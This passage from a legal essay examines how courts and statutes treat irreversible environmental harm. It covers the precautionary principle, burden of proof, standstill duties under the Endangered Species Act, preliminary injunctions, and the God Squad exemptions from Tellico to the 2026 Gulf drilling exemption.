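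The reasoning in Arrow and Fisher's redwood example also applies to this case. If VicForests waited and a search found no frogs, it could still log, but if it logged first, any later discovery of frogs would come too late to protect them. Evidence about two threatened owl species showed how long the damage could last, because tree hollows big enough for them take at least 150 to 200 years to form, even in the fastest-growing eucalypts.

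The court barred logging until qualified people had surveyed the blocks for the frogs and the spot-tailed quoll, a carnivorous marsupial, and officials had finished reviewing the owls' reserves. A model had identified some of those reserves as habitat, but nobody had detected the owls there. Osborn declined to extend the principle to hollow-bearing trees themselves because rules the state added in 2009 already protected them adequately.

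The injunction rested on fixed rules as well as precaution. People had detected the long-footed potoroo, a small marsupial, and exceptionally dense populations of gliders in the blocks, and the rules required the state to set aside habitat for both. Those rules could permanently close forest to logging. The precautionary part of the order required only more information, and Osborn wrote that the precautionary principle would not require a permanent ban at Brown Mountain.

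Later challenges didn't always succeed. In a 2012 case, according to Preston, the same court found that logging posed no real threat because measures were already in place to protect threatened wildlife, and an appeal failed. *Environment East Gippsland Inc v VicForests (No 4)* (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2022) concerned gliders across two forest regions. The campaigners won, and according to their own press release, the rulings halted logging in "large swathes" of both regions (Environment East Gippsland, 2023). The court dismissed VicForests' appeal in June 2023 (Supreme Court of Victoria, summary of judgment in *VicForests v Environment East Gippsland Inc & Anor*, 2023). A month earlier, the state government had announced that it would end commercial logging of native forest in January 2024, citing litigation as one reason. A series of limited orders, each proportionate when made, can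 evidently help to end an industry.

### Who has to prove it

In the Australian cases, the burden of proof moves to the developer only after the challenger has proved a threat and considerable uncertainty. India's Supreme Court placed it on the developer from the start in *Vellore Citizens Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996), a case about tanneries in the state of Tamil Nadu that were releasing untreated waste onto fields and roadsides and into waterways. The court declared the precautionary principle part of Indian law and held that the "onus of proof" is on the developer or industrialist to show that an action is "environmentally benign".

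This especially helps poor plaintiffs, because a village with a foul well can't easily pay for a toxicologist, whereas the factory knows what it discharges. But nobody can prove an activity entirely harmless. Preston's version is easier to satisfy, since a developer only has to show that the threat is negligible. The Indian court also stated the principle in terms of "serious *and* irreversible damage", although the Rio tradition it drew on uses "or". It gave no sign that it meant to narrow the test, so the "and" may be accidental.

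In *Vellore*, the court had reports that nearly 35,000 hectares of farmland had become partly or wholly unfit for cultivation, and that tanneries had polluted 350 of the 467 wells in one survey. It fined the tanneries and ordered them to install pollution controls or close. The evidence of damage would have met an ordinary burden of proof, so the case doesn't show what difference the reversed burden makes when harm is in doubt.

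The Indian court limited the rule four years later in the *Narmada* case, which concerned a large dam on the Narmada River. It held that the burden ordinarily falls on a developer when the extent of the likely damage is unknown, as with a polluting factory. It considered the effects of a dam well understood and let construction continue. The distinction follows the logic of precaution, but it spares the developer the special burden even when the known damage is as irreversible as flooding a valley. Opponents then have to rely on ordinary rules of prevention, which may be weaker.

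The burden of proof was more relevant at Brown Mountain, because VicForests had to disprove the threat to the frogs and called no specialist to do it. But the group might well have won under ordinary rules too, since its expert evidence went unanswered.

### The World Court on the Danube and the climate

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, has been more cautious. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989, Hungary suspended and later abandoned its share of the work, partly because it feared for its drinking water and wetlands. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting much of the river into a canal on its own territory. Hungary argued that a state of "ecological necessity" excused its breach of the treaty.

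In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice wrote that environmental protection requires vigilance and prevention because of the "often irreversible character of damage to the environment" and the limits of reparation. It accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns involved an essential interest but rejected its plea of necessity. The court held that a state pleading necessity must establish a grave and imminent peril, and that "mere apprehension" of a possible one isn't enough. A distant danger could qualify as imminent only if it was certain to arrive. The court also found that Hungary had other ways to protect itself, such as treating its water.

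The court found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully too, by putting its diversion into operation. It held that the treaty was still in force and told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the project, to look again at the power plant's environmental effects. So the passage on irreversibility supported a duty to keep reviewing the project but didn't give Hungary a right to stop work on it. Necessity is a deliberately strict defense for breaking an international obligation, so the case is a poor guide to how the court would treat an uncertain threat before the states involved had signed a treaty.

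In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a pulp mill on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the two countries' agreement, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. On this point the court disagreed with both the Indian and the Australian courts.

The court returned to precaution on 23 July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change. It treated the precautionary approach as a guide to interpreting those obligations, and as part of the due diligence that states owe when their activities risk significant harm to the environment. States should not put off preventive measures because the science is uncertain. Given the gravity of the threat, the court set a stringent standard of diligence. It also accepted that restoring what climate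 change has damaged may prove impossible, in which case a responsible state may have to pay compensation. (The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further earlier that month, in an opinion that placed some irreversible environmental harm under an absolute prohibition.)

The opinion isn't binding, and climate change is an odd test of precaution. The court relied on reports by the UN's climate science panel, which leave little doubt that emissions cause serious harm. On Preston's reasoning, then, most of the case for cutting emissions rests on prevention. Precaution matters more for questions that are still uncertain, such as how soon an ice sheet might pass the point where its collapse becomes unstoppable, because by the time the answer is certain, it could be too late to prevent the loss.

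### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that, taken seriously, it forbids every option (*Laws of Fear*, 2005). A regulator who bans a new drug because it might have fatal side effects leaves patients with a disease it might have cured. A government that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. These refusals also risk serious harm, so a principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm forbids them too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, often the risks of leaving things as they are.

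His objection is to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation whenever there is a possible risk and make the developer prove safety. He accepts the weaker claim that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, which is roughly what the Rio Declaration says. But courts have derived stronger rules from Rio's wording. *Vellore* requires proof that an activity is benign, and under *Telstra* an official may have to assume harm that nobody has proved, so his objection applies to these rules.

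One reply, which Preston uses, is to require evidence of a threat before the precautionary principle applies. He quotes the legal scholar Frank Cross, who said the principle's "truly fatal flaw" is its supporters' assumption that health measures can't themselves harm health. Preston concludes that officials should not act on speculative threats. *Telstra* supports this conclusion. If residents' fears had been enough, the court would have had no way to choose between them and a fear that poor coverage would delay an ambulance. Requiring evidence settled that case, but it only removes weak claims. When a nuclear plant and a coal plant both pose plausible, serious threats, both meet the requirement, and the official still faces the problem Sunstein described.

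Proportionate measures are another option, since "forbid" and "allow" are rarely the only choices. At Brown Mountain, for example, a survey protected the frogs at little cost to the timber business. Courts in New South Wales have often approved projects under adaptive management, in which the operator monitors the effects against set goals and changes its methods if it misses them. Preston lists a pearl farm, several coal mines and a limestone quarry whose groundwater contained tiny animals that the digging might harm. He insists that adaptive management isn't a "suck it and see" approach.

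Adaptive management has a weakness when damage is permanent, because monitoring may detect the loss of animals only after it has happened. In a 2014 case, New Zealand's Supreme Court allowed salmon farms to expand in stages, but its criteria for adaptive management include whether operators can remedy the effects before they become irreversible. A South Australian court refused a tuna farm because nobody could put a workable adaptive management system in place. In 2013, a New South Wales judge refused an open-cut coal mine after finding that the promised measures, including protecting habitat elsewhere, were unlikely to prevent serious and irreversible harm to an endangered ecological community.

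Refusal can be provisional too. In 1993, the same New South Wales court refused a license for a road because scientists knew so little about the Giant Burrowing Frog, one of the species at Brown Mountain, but it left the developer free to return with better information. A tribunal in Western Australia turned down housing near dusty industrial sites until the developer had monitored the air, but the tribunal still wasn't satisfied after the monitoring, partly because climate change was likely to make the dust worse.

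These cases support proportionality fairly well, at least where a pause has few drawbacks and scientists know what to look for. Those conditions don't hold for a medicine that patients need this year, or for a danger that would appear only after decades.

The remaining reply is to compare the risks on both sides. The Australian versions of the precautionary principle explicitly call for this, telling decision-makers to assess the "risk-weighted consequences of various options". But it fits poorly with the other half of Preston's method, which requires officials to assume that the harm will happen unless the developer shows that the threat is negligible. Suppose a proposed dam has a 5 percent chance of wiping out a fish species, a loss that people value at 100, and would replace a coal plant whose pollution is certain to do damage worth 20. Weighted by probability, the loss from the dam is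 5, so building it looks better. If the developer can't show that the threat to the fish is negligible, the official has to count the full 100, and the dam looks far worse.

Peel makes a similar criticism, arguing that officials should weigh the risks of each option without assuming that the harm will occur. Preston doubts that anyone would seriously weigh damage without assuming it would occur. That seems wrong when there is a usable estimate of its probability, such as 5 percent. His position is more attractive when nobody can estimate the probability, which is the situation the principle was meant for, because an official who needs a number may otherwise write down zero.

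The assumption does avoid paralysis, because it requires the person proposing the dam to disprove harm but doesn't require the owner of the coal plant to prove anything. It therefore favors whatever already exists, which is the bias that Sunstein suspected. The bias did little damage at Brown Mountain, since leaving the forest alone for a season preserved both the frogs and the timber. None of these courts had to choose between two irreversible environmental losses, one from acting and one from waiting, so we can learn little from the cases about whether the comparison would work in that situation, where officials most need it.

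## Holding things still until a review or a court has decided

In the Brown Mountain case, the judge barred logging until surveys for rare frogs were finished, because the results would be useful only if the forest was still standing. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a similar standstill duty begins when an agency opens a review, without a court order. Elsewhere, someone usually has to ask a court for a temporary order and show irreparable harm.

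### A pause inside the Endangered Species Act

Federal agencies must ensure that nothing they carry out, fund or permit is likely to jeopardize a listed species or damage habitat the government has marked as critical to that species. If a project might do either, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service, or the National Marine Fisheries Service for most sea life. That service replies with a "biological opinion" on the likely effects. If the service predicts jeopardy, it suggests "reasonable and prudent alternatives" to the project.

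Under Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act, once consultation starts, neither the agency nor a permit applicant may make "any irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would foreclose reasonable and prudent alternatives. Congress added the rule in 1978, after the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam to protect the snail darter, a small fish.

Section 7(d) uses almost the same phrase as NEPA, but with "or" where NEPA has "and". If "irreversible" and "irretrievable" have the separate meanings that agencies give them, "or" makes the rule far wider, because nearly every use of land or water gives up some output for good. The rest of the sentence narrows the rule again, since a commitment violates section 7(d) only if it closes off an alternative that would protect the species. Suppose a company wants to drill beside a stream with a rare trout and could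 drill on a ridge instead. During the biologists' review, the company may burn diesel surveying both sites, even though the diesel can't be recovered, but the agency may not sign a lease that guarantees the company the site by the stream.

The Act doesn't define these terms. It also leaves unclear when the standstill ends, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Circuit Courts Give Go-Ahead to OCS Lease Sales* (1980) pointed out. The wildlife agency normally has 90 days to give its opinion. But when the Interior Department asked about oil leases off northern Alaska, the fisheries service said it knew too little to judge the danger to whales, and the two agencies began a five-year research program. The standstill would last about three months if consultation ends when the opinion arrives, but it could last five years if consultation ends only when the danger is known. The D.C. Circuit found that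 it didn't have to decide between these readings.

### Oil leases and whales

Courts had to apply the rule to offshore oil almost immediately. US law divides an offshore project into a lease sale, exploration, and development and production, and the Interior Secretary must approve a company's plans for each stage after the sale. Between 1979 and 1984, three appeals court rulings let lease sales go ahead even though nobody knew how drilling would affect endangered whales.

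The first concerned Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground off Massachusetts that right and humpback whales also use. Opponents of the sale argued that, once it took place, the Secretary could cancel a lease only under the offshore leasing statute, which protects whales less strictly than the Endangered Species Act. They said the sale would therefore permanently commit a resource, namely the Secretary's power to apply the stricter law.

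In *Conservation Law Foundation of New England, Inc. v. Andrus* (1979), Chief Judge Frank Coffin rejected this. He reasoned that the Endangered Species Act applies to everything the Secretary does, including a later decision on an exploration plan, so every lease contains an unwritten term that the Secretary will obey the Act. The notice of sale didn't mention this term, and Coffin conceded that unhappy buyers might have argued that it didn't exist if his ruling hadn't closed off that argument. In effect, he based the authority to preclude drilling on the Act instead of the lease.

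A year later, Judge Malcolm Wilkey followed the same reasoning in *North Slope Borough v. Andrus*, which concerned leases in the Beaufort Sea, where bowhead whales migrate and the Inupiat hunt them. Companies had bid more than $1 billion for the leases, which at first allowed little except surveys and test structures. The companies couldn't bore more than 300 feet into loose seabed or 50 feet into solid formations. Wilkey thought nobody could plan sensibly for the area without the data from this work. He saw no breach of section 7(d), partly because the companies knew they might lose what they spent.

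Wilkey accepted that a biological opinion can't deal with just one stage, because the aim of the policy was "pumping oil" and not "leasing tracts". But he judged compliance in light of all the later reviews, which makes the concession rather hard to apply. (The Environmental Law Reporter took him to mean that only the lease stage counted. The Ninth Circuit later took him to mean the whole project.)

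In *Village of False Pass v. Clark* (1984, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter), the Secretary of the Interior had signed the notice for an oil and gas lease sale in the Bering Sea two days before the final biological opinion arrived. The villagers suing him admitted that the sale was not an irreversible or irretrievable commitment, so the early signature didn't violate the Endangered Species Act's ban on such commitments during consultation. They objected that the Secretary had only a plan to protect gray and right whales later. Judge Clifford Wallace considered a plan sufficient because the Act would apply again to each exploration plan and drilling permit, and the Secretary had reserved the power to suspend drilling when migrating whales came near.

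Judge William Canby agreed about the whales but dissented on NEPA, and his dissent identifies a gap in the staged approach. The Secretary can refuse to lease a tract for any reason before a sale, but afterwards he can generally cancel a lease on environmental grounds only if continued activity "would probably cause serious harm". A spill of 100,000 barrels would be catastrophic but is unlikely, so even a Secretary who took the danger seriously would never have grounds to cancel because of that risk. The majority replied that regulations gave him wider powers to suspend work and reject plans, but Canby pointed out that a suspension is temporary, while the chance of a spill lasts as long as the drilling does. He seems right that a power to refuse later protects against rare disasters only if the Secretary can use it when the probability of harm is small.

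### Grizzly bears and water contracts

In *Conner v. Burford*, the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether the staged approach also worked on land. The NEPA claims depended on which of the Montana leases let the government refuse drilling, but the endangered-species claims concerned all of them. The Fish and Wildlife Service had given an opinion on the lease sale alone, saying it knew too little about later drilling, and had promised to consult again at each step. The government relied on a clause in every lease that let it forbid activity harmful to listed species.

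The Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that the Service had to assess every stage, from the lease sale to the abandonment of the wells, before the government sold any leases. It had to use the best data available, and it had a good deal of data. The challengers noted that three-quarters of the area studied was already designated as essential or occupied habitat for protected species. The majority distinguished the offshore cases because Congress had divided offshore projects into stages, with a review at each one, but had not done so for leases on land.

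The government also argued that the sale was not an irreversible commitment. The majority called this irrelevant, because section 7(d) preserves the status quo during a full consultation and doesn't allow a partial one. When the oil companies appealed, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court whether agencies may consult in increments as long as they finish before any irreversible commitment. The Court declined to hear the case.

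Wallace, who had written *False Pass*, dissented. In his view, a lease clause that lets the government stop a project has the same effect as a statute that lets it do so. The buyers had acquired a right of first refusal, as the majority said of the NSO leases, and they knew they might lose their money. He also found the majority's reasoning inconsistent. On NEPA, his colleagues presumed that agencies would obey the law later, but on endangered species they apparently expected officials to give in once a company had spent enough.

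He has a good case on legal power. The majority objected that the clause let companies examine the wildlife themselves, and that it didn't expressly allow officials to halt work that had begun. A better-drafted clause would fix both problems. The majority was more persuasive about bears and wolves, which need large territories. Suppose a valley could hold forty wells, each of which would spoil 2 percent of its bear habitat. No single well would threaten the bears, and officials who considered the wells one at a time might not see a problem until the twenty-fifth, when half the habitat had gone. An opinion on the whole plan would have to consider at the start how many wells the valley can take.

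The court left the leases in force but barred any work on the surface until the agencies complied, which in effect turned every lease into a no-surface-occupancy (NSO) lease. It also told officials to disregard the commitments in the existing leases when they did their new studies. This instruction addresses the right problem, but it is hard to check whether officials have followed it.

The same court went further ten years later in *NRDC v. Houston* (1998). The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the western states, had renewed long-term contracts to supply irrigation districts with water from Friant Dam in California before it completed the required consultation. The Ninth Circuit held that signing the contracts violated section 7(d) and upheld an order canceling them. It refused to accept "post-hoc assessments of a done deal" as a cure for the violation.

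*Houston* fits the offshore cases better than *Conner* does. An offshore lease gave a company the right to ask for approval, while the water contracts promised delivery. The water contracts are also a case where the "or" in section 7(d) could matter. A river can refill when the diversions stop, so years of diverted water look more like an irretrievable loss than an irreversible one. But courts haven't read NEPA's "and" strictly enough to exclude such contracts. The Ninth Circuit had already applied NEPA to water options in 1979.

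### A causeway that Maine could remove

Section 7(d) protects only listed species, and only during consultation. Anyone with a different complaint has to ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether irreparable harm will occur without the order, how the harms to the two sides compare, and whether the order is in the public interest.

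In 1983, the Interior Department was about to auction another 488 tracts near Georges Bank. After writing its EIS, it had cut its average estimate of the oil there by 97 percent, from 1.73 billion barrels to 55.7 million, but it had not issued a revised EIS. A trial judge stopped the auction the day before it was due. On appeal, the government argued that a sale alone does no harm and that the court could cancel the leases later.

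In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Watt*, Breyer (1983), then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, explained why canceling the leases later might not help. By the time of a final ruling, the oil companies would have put time and effort into their plans, and federal and state agencies would have made their own plans around the leases. Each step would be "a link in a chain of bureaucratic commitment". The court could order a new EIS, but the people reading it would already have made up their minds. Coffin, who had let the earlier Georges Bank sale proceed, was also on this panel.

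The Supreme Court seemed to undercut the argument four years later in *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987). Alaskan villages had tried to stop oil exploration in the Bering Sea because the Interior Secretary hadn't followed a statute that protects subsistence hunting and fishing. The Ninth Circuit presumed irreparable harm because the agency had failed to evaluate the effects thoroughly. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption. It agreed that environmental injury is "often permanent or at least of long duration", and that a court should usually grant an injunction if such injury is likely enough. In this case the injury wasn't likely enough, and the companies stood to lose about $70 million they had committed to exploration.

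A trial judge in Maine concluded that *Gambell* had ended the momentum argument. The state wanted to build a cargo port on Sears Island, 940 acres of undeveloped land, and connect the island to the mainland with a causeway. The Sierra Club said the EIS was inadequate, and three federal environmental agencies broadly agreed. Among other complaints, the Sierra Club said the port would require clearing 124 acres, not the 50 the EIS had estimated. The judge refused to halt the work because Maine could practicably remove the causeway if it lost the case, which would substantially restore the site.

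Breyer (1989), in *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, disagreed. He accepted that Maine could remove the causeway but doubted that anyone would. By the time of a ruling, the island might have businesses and residents who would press the government to keep the link. Local people might put up with damage they would have opposed at the start. He added that building the causeway and then removing it would mean destroying and reseeding the clam beds twice. California's guidelines similarly base their treatment of new highways on whether anyone is likely to reverse a change.

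Breyer insisted that he was describing harm to the environment, not to procedure. The harm is the added risk of real damage because officials decided without the facts and will be reluctant to reconsider. He distinguished *Gambell* by the final remedy available in each case. The Alaskan statute limits the damage an agency may choose to do, so a judge can eventually order the agency to change course. Under NEPA, a judge can order only a better document, which makes an early order more valuable. Breyer's court returned the case to the trial judge, who then halted the port, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) records.

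One objection is that almost any project gathers supporters once it begins, so the argument could bring back the presumption that *Gambell* rejected. Breyer answered that momentum only meets the first requirement a challenger faces, and the judge must still weigh the harms on both sides. Not all other courts agreed with him. According to the Department of Justice, the losing side in a later dispute over a disposal site told the Supreme Court that the Second Circuit required actual or threatened environmental harm and so conflicted with Breyer's rulings.

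Evidence for the momentum itself is weak. After the court in *Metcalf* made NOAA redo its assessment of the Makah whale hunt, the government approved the hunt again. It could have done so because of momentum or because its first decision was right.

### From possible harm to likely harm

The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) that challengers must show irreparable harm is *likely*. Environmental groups wanted the Navy's sonar training off southern California limited until the Navy had finished an EIS, because they feared the training would injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough, given the strength of the groups' case. The Navy said it had trained there for forty years without a documented injury to a marine mammal.

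The stricter standard didn't really decide the case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that even if the groups had proved irreparable injury, the need for realistic training would outweigh it. In a separate opinion, Breyer, by then on the Court, repeated part of his old argument, that much of the harm NEPA aims to prevent has already happened when an agency decides without an EIS. But he too thought the evidence didn't justify the two restrictions the Navy was challenging.

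*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned alfalfa engineered to survive weedkiller. The Agriculture Department had allowed unrestricted planting without an EIS. A trial judge canceled that approval and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it had written one. Growers of conventional alfalfa feared that bees would carry the engineered gene into their fields, from which nobody could reliably remove it.

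The Supreme Court left the cancellation in place but lifted the ban on limited planting. The growers could challenge any later decision by the department to allow some planting. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Watt*, in which Breyer wrote that a challenger "cannot be stopped at the threshold" just because further steps lie between a decision and the damage. Breyer took no part in *Monsanto* because the trial judge was his brother. The department finished its EIS and again approved unrestricted planting in January 2011.

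*Seven County* has since made it harder to use a flawed EIS to overturn an approval. Breyer's reasoning implies that an early order now matters more, because the final remedy is weaker.

It also isn't always obvious what holding things still means. A federal agency closed about 967 square miles of sea off Maine to lobster gear with buoy lines from October to January, because the lines can entangle endangered right whales. A trial judge temporarily blocked the closure, but the First Circuit overturned that order in 2022. The order had let the lobster fleet keep fishing as before, which meant more rope in the whales' waters than the closure would have allowed. A rule that protects the status quo therefore has to specify whether it means the state of the sea or the activities of the people who use it.

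### Beetles in the Białowieża Forest

The European Union's Court of Justice can also order temporary measures, but only if the case is plausible, the matter is urgent (meaning there is a threat of serious and irreparable harm), and the balance of interests favors the order. In 2016, Poland nearly tripled the amount of timber that foresters could cut in one district of the Białowieża Forest, one of the last large areas of ancient lowland forest in Europe. Poland said the foresters had to remove spruces infested with bark beetles. The European Commission believed the logging broke EU nature law and took Poland to court.

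In July 2017, the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop logging, except where public safety required it. Poland kept logging, relying on the exception. On 20 November, the full Grand Chamber confirmed the order and defined the exception much more narrowly. It also gave Poland fifteen days to report what it had done to comply, and warned that Poland would have to pay at least €100,000 a day for any further violation. The EU treaty doesn't expressly provide for penalties for breaking temporary orders, so the judges inferred the power to impose them from the need to make such orders effective.

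Each side claimed that the other's course would do irreparable harm. The Commission argued that felled old trees could not be replaced, and Poland argued that the beetles would destroy protected habitat if foresters stopped work. The Court compared the two claims over the time that the order would last, which it expected to be a matter of months. Trees felled in that time would be lost permanently, whereas Poland hadn't explained why such a short pause would cause serious and irreparable damage.

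The Court also relied on the precautionary principle, and required harm to be foreseeable with a sufficient degree of probability. That standard seems easier to meet than the one in *Winter*, though the wording leaves room for argument. In April 2018 the Court ruled that Poland's logging decisions had been unlawful.

### The East Wing of the White House

A court can stop work only if somebody asks it to before the work is finished. On 20 October 2025, contractors began demolishing the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom President Trump wanted, and they finished within days.

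The National Capital Planning Commission, which reviews federal building projects in Washington, had not reviewed this one. Its chairman, Will Scharf, also a White House aide, had said in September that the commission had authority over construction but not demolition. On that reading, the commission's review left out the demolition, which, unlike the new construction, no later president could undo.

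The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit that Congress chartered, asked for a pause on the second day of the demolition but didn't sue until 12 December, seven weeks later. The government's lawyers argued that complaints about the demolition were moot, because nobody could reverse it, and that complaints about the ballroom were premature, because the plans weren't final. They also said there was no irreparable harm, since work above ground wouldn't start until April.

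Each of these arguments is ordinary, but together they leave very little time in which anyone could have won, because a challenge is too early until the plans are final and too late once the building is gone. An alert challenger might still have reached a judge on the first morning, so the Trust's own delay explains part of the outcome.

Judge Richard Leon refused to issue an immediate order in mid-December, but he warned the government not to do underground work that would determine the shape of the ballroom above it. His warning is close to the standard in section 7(d), which allows work to continue as long as it doesn't foreclose alternatives. The lawsuit continued into 2026 as a dispute over the ballroom.

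### Two ways to be wrong

Before a final ruling, a judge can err by delaying a lawful and useful project or by allowing damage that the ruling can't repair. In 1986, Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit proposed comparing the two errors by multiplying the harm each would cause by the chance of making it.

Suppose a state is building a causeway across a marsh, and a court will rule in six months on whether it should be built. Stopping work until then would cost $3 million. The judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the challengers are right. If the judge stops the work, there is a 90 percent chance that the delay was a mistake, so the expected cost is $2.7 million. The expected cost of letting the work continue depends on what would happen to the causeway if the challengers won. The table assumes that losing the marsh would be as bad as losing $40 million, and that removing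 the causeway would cost $10 million and restore the marsh.

| If the causeway proves to be a mistake | Loss | Expected cost of allowing work | Expected cost of stopping work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The marsh never recovers | $40 million | $4 million | $2.7 million | Stop |
| The state removes the causeway | $10 million | $1 million | $2.7 million | Allow |
| There is a one-in-four chance that the state removes it | $32.5 million | $3.25 million | $2.7 million | Stop |

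The trial judge's reasoning in *Marsh* fits the second row, because removal was practicable. Breyer's argument puts the case in the third row, where the engineering is the same and only the prediction about what people will do is different.

*Winter* would produce a different result. Challengers with a 10 percent chance of being right aren't likely to succeed, so on a strict reading they get no order in any of the three rows, even where allowing the work has the larger expected loss. The Ninth Circuit softens this by accepting "serious questions" about the merits when the balance of hardship tips sharply toward the challenger, but it still requires likely irreparable harm. There is a case for the stricter rule, because judges can't measure a 10 percent chance very accurately and a challenger who only wants delay can describe almost any loss as enormous.

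The length of the delay also changes the answer. If the case took two years and the delay cost $12 million, the expected cost of stopping work would be $10.8 million, and the judge should allow the work in every row. Even a short order can cause a much longer delay. In November 1979, a Supreme Court justice blocked the first Georges Bank sale for three days. The auction date passed during that time, so the Interior Department had to give notice again and hold the sale six weeks later. The lawsuits delayed the sale by almost two years in all, according to Fryer (1979), in *CLF v. Andrus and Oil Drilling on George's Bank*.

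Federal rules normally require a challenger who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which covers the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Courts often set only a token amount for environmental groups, because few could afford a bond that covered those losses in full. The developer therefore absorbs most of the loss when a project is wrongly delayed, while the public bears the harm when one is wrongly allowed to proceed.

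The $40 million is the least reliable figure in the example, because nobody has a good way to price a marsh. But the judge doesn't need an exact price. With a six-month delay and a 10 percent chance that the challengers are right, stopping the work is the better choice whenever losing the marsh permanently would be worse than losing $27 million.

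## Forbidding irreversible harm and granting exceptions

A judge who halts construction of a causeway for six months must still decide whether anyone may build it. Under NEPA, construction can go ahead even if the damage is permanent, as long as the agency has studied that damage. Some other laws forbid the damage, though those that bind in practice usually let someone grant an exception.

The broadest ban is in the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in October 1982. Under principle 11, activities "likely to cause irreversible damage to nature shall be avoided". Under the next clause, proponents of activities that only pose a significant risk must show that the benefits outweigh the potential damage. The drafters left this balancing test out of the clause on irreversible damage, so on a literal reading no benefit can justify such damage.

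However, the Charter is a non-binding General Assembly resolution. It passed with 111 states in favor, the United States against and 18 abstaining. It calls on states to put its principles into their own law while taking full account of their sovereignty over natural resources. It doesn't define irreversible damage or appoint anyone to rule on it. Governments could agree to a ban without exceptions partly because it couldn't be enforced against them.

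In 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the main human rights treaty of the Americas, drew on three passages of the Charter when it discussed the rights of nature. It didn't quote the clause on irreversible damage in that discussion, but it went on to announce its own ban on such damage.

### The snail darter and the committee

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 is much narrower than the Charter, but it is binding. Its first major test was the Tellico Dam, which the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, began building on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist discovered the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the stretch that the reservoir would flood. The Interior Department listed it as endangered in 1975. Congress kept funding the dam, and by 1978 it had spent more than $100 million and the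 dam was almost finished.

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court voted six to three to stop the Tellico Dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Endangered Species Act's duty not to jeopardize a listed species had no exception for projects already under way. In his reading, Congress meant to halt extinction "whatever the cost" and treated the value of a species as "incalculable", so judges could not weigh the snail darter, a small fish, against the money at stake. His reading goes further than Sunstein's idea of a unique loss, because Burger thought Congress had already decided that such a loss outweighed everything else.

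Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the result absurd and predicted that Congress would change the law. Congress did so within five months. The 1978 amendments created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", which has six senior federal officials and a member from each affected state. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes the normal procedure, under which the committee can exempt a project only if it has no reasonable and prudent alternative, its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and it is regionally or nationally significant. The applicant must also have acted in good faith and must not have made an irreversible commitment during the wildlife review in breach of section 7(d), the standstill duty. This keeps applicants from building first and then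 using the expense to argue for an exemption.

Congress told the committee to consider Tellico straight away, and in January 1979 the committee unanimously refused an exemption. Charles Schultze, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, pointed out that the dam was about 95 percent complete and that finishing it still wouldn't pay. Unlike in the gas-field example, the money already spent wasn't enough to persuade the committee to approve the project. On the same day, the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, on conditions meant to protect the whooping cranes downstream.

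Tellico's supporters then bypassed the committee. In September 1979 Congress attached a clause to a spending bill ordering TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act, and TVA closed the gates that November.

The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers and found more populations from 1980 on, and the government took the fish off the list in 2022. In 2025 a team that included the Yale biologist Thomas Near concluded that it had always been a population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species. Other losses in the valley were harder to undo. The reservoir covered the sites of Cherokee towns, including Tanasi, which gave Tennessee its name. The ban covered only species, so it did not protect those sites, and the case for saving the valley had to rely on the snail darter.

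### Gulf drilling in 2026

The committee granted one more exemption in the twentieth century, in 1992, for 13 timber sales in Oregon forest where the northern spotted owl lived. A court questioned whether the White House had improperly lobbied members, and the government later withdrew its request. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Interior Secretary to convene the committee at least every three months to consider applications, but it did not meet until 31 March 2026. That was its first meeting in more than thirty years, and it approved an exemption in 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation (2026).

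The exemption covers oil and gas activities in federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico. Time (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous. *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) called the exemption the broadest in the law's history. It was also the first granted on grounds of national security. Under section 7(j) of the Act, the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for that reason. Congress didn't make clear whether the committee must still follow the ordinary procedure. If it need not, the Secretary in effect makes the decision alone.

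Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his finding to the Interior Secretary on 13 March, during an oil shock that the Mississippi Free Press linked to the war with Iran. Harvard EELP's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026) explains that he based the finding on the effects of lawsuits by environmental groups. He argued that the lawsuits threatened to halt production, which would disrupt military operations and help adversaries such as Iran and Russia.

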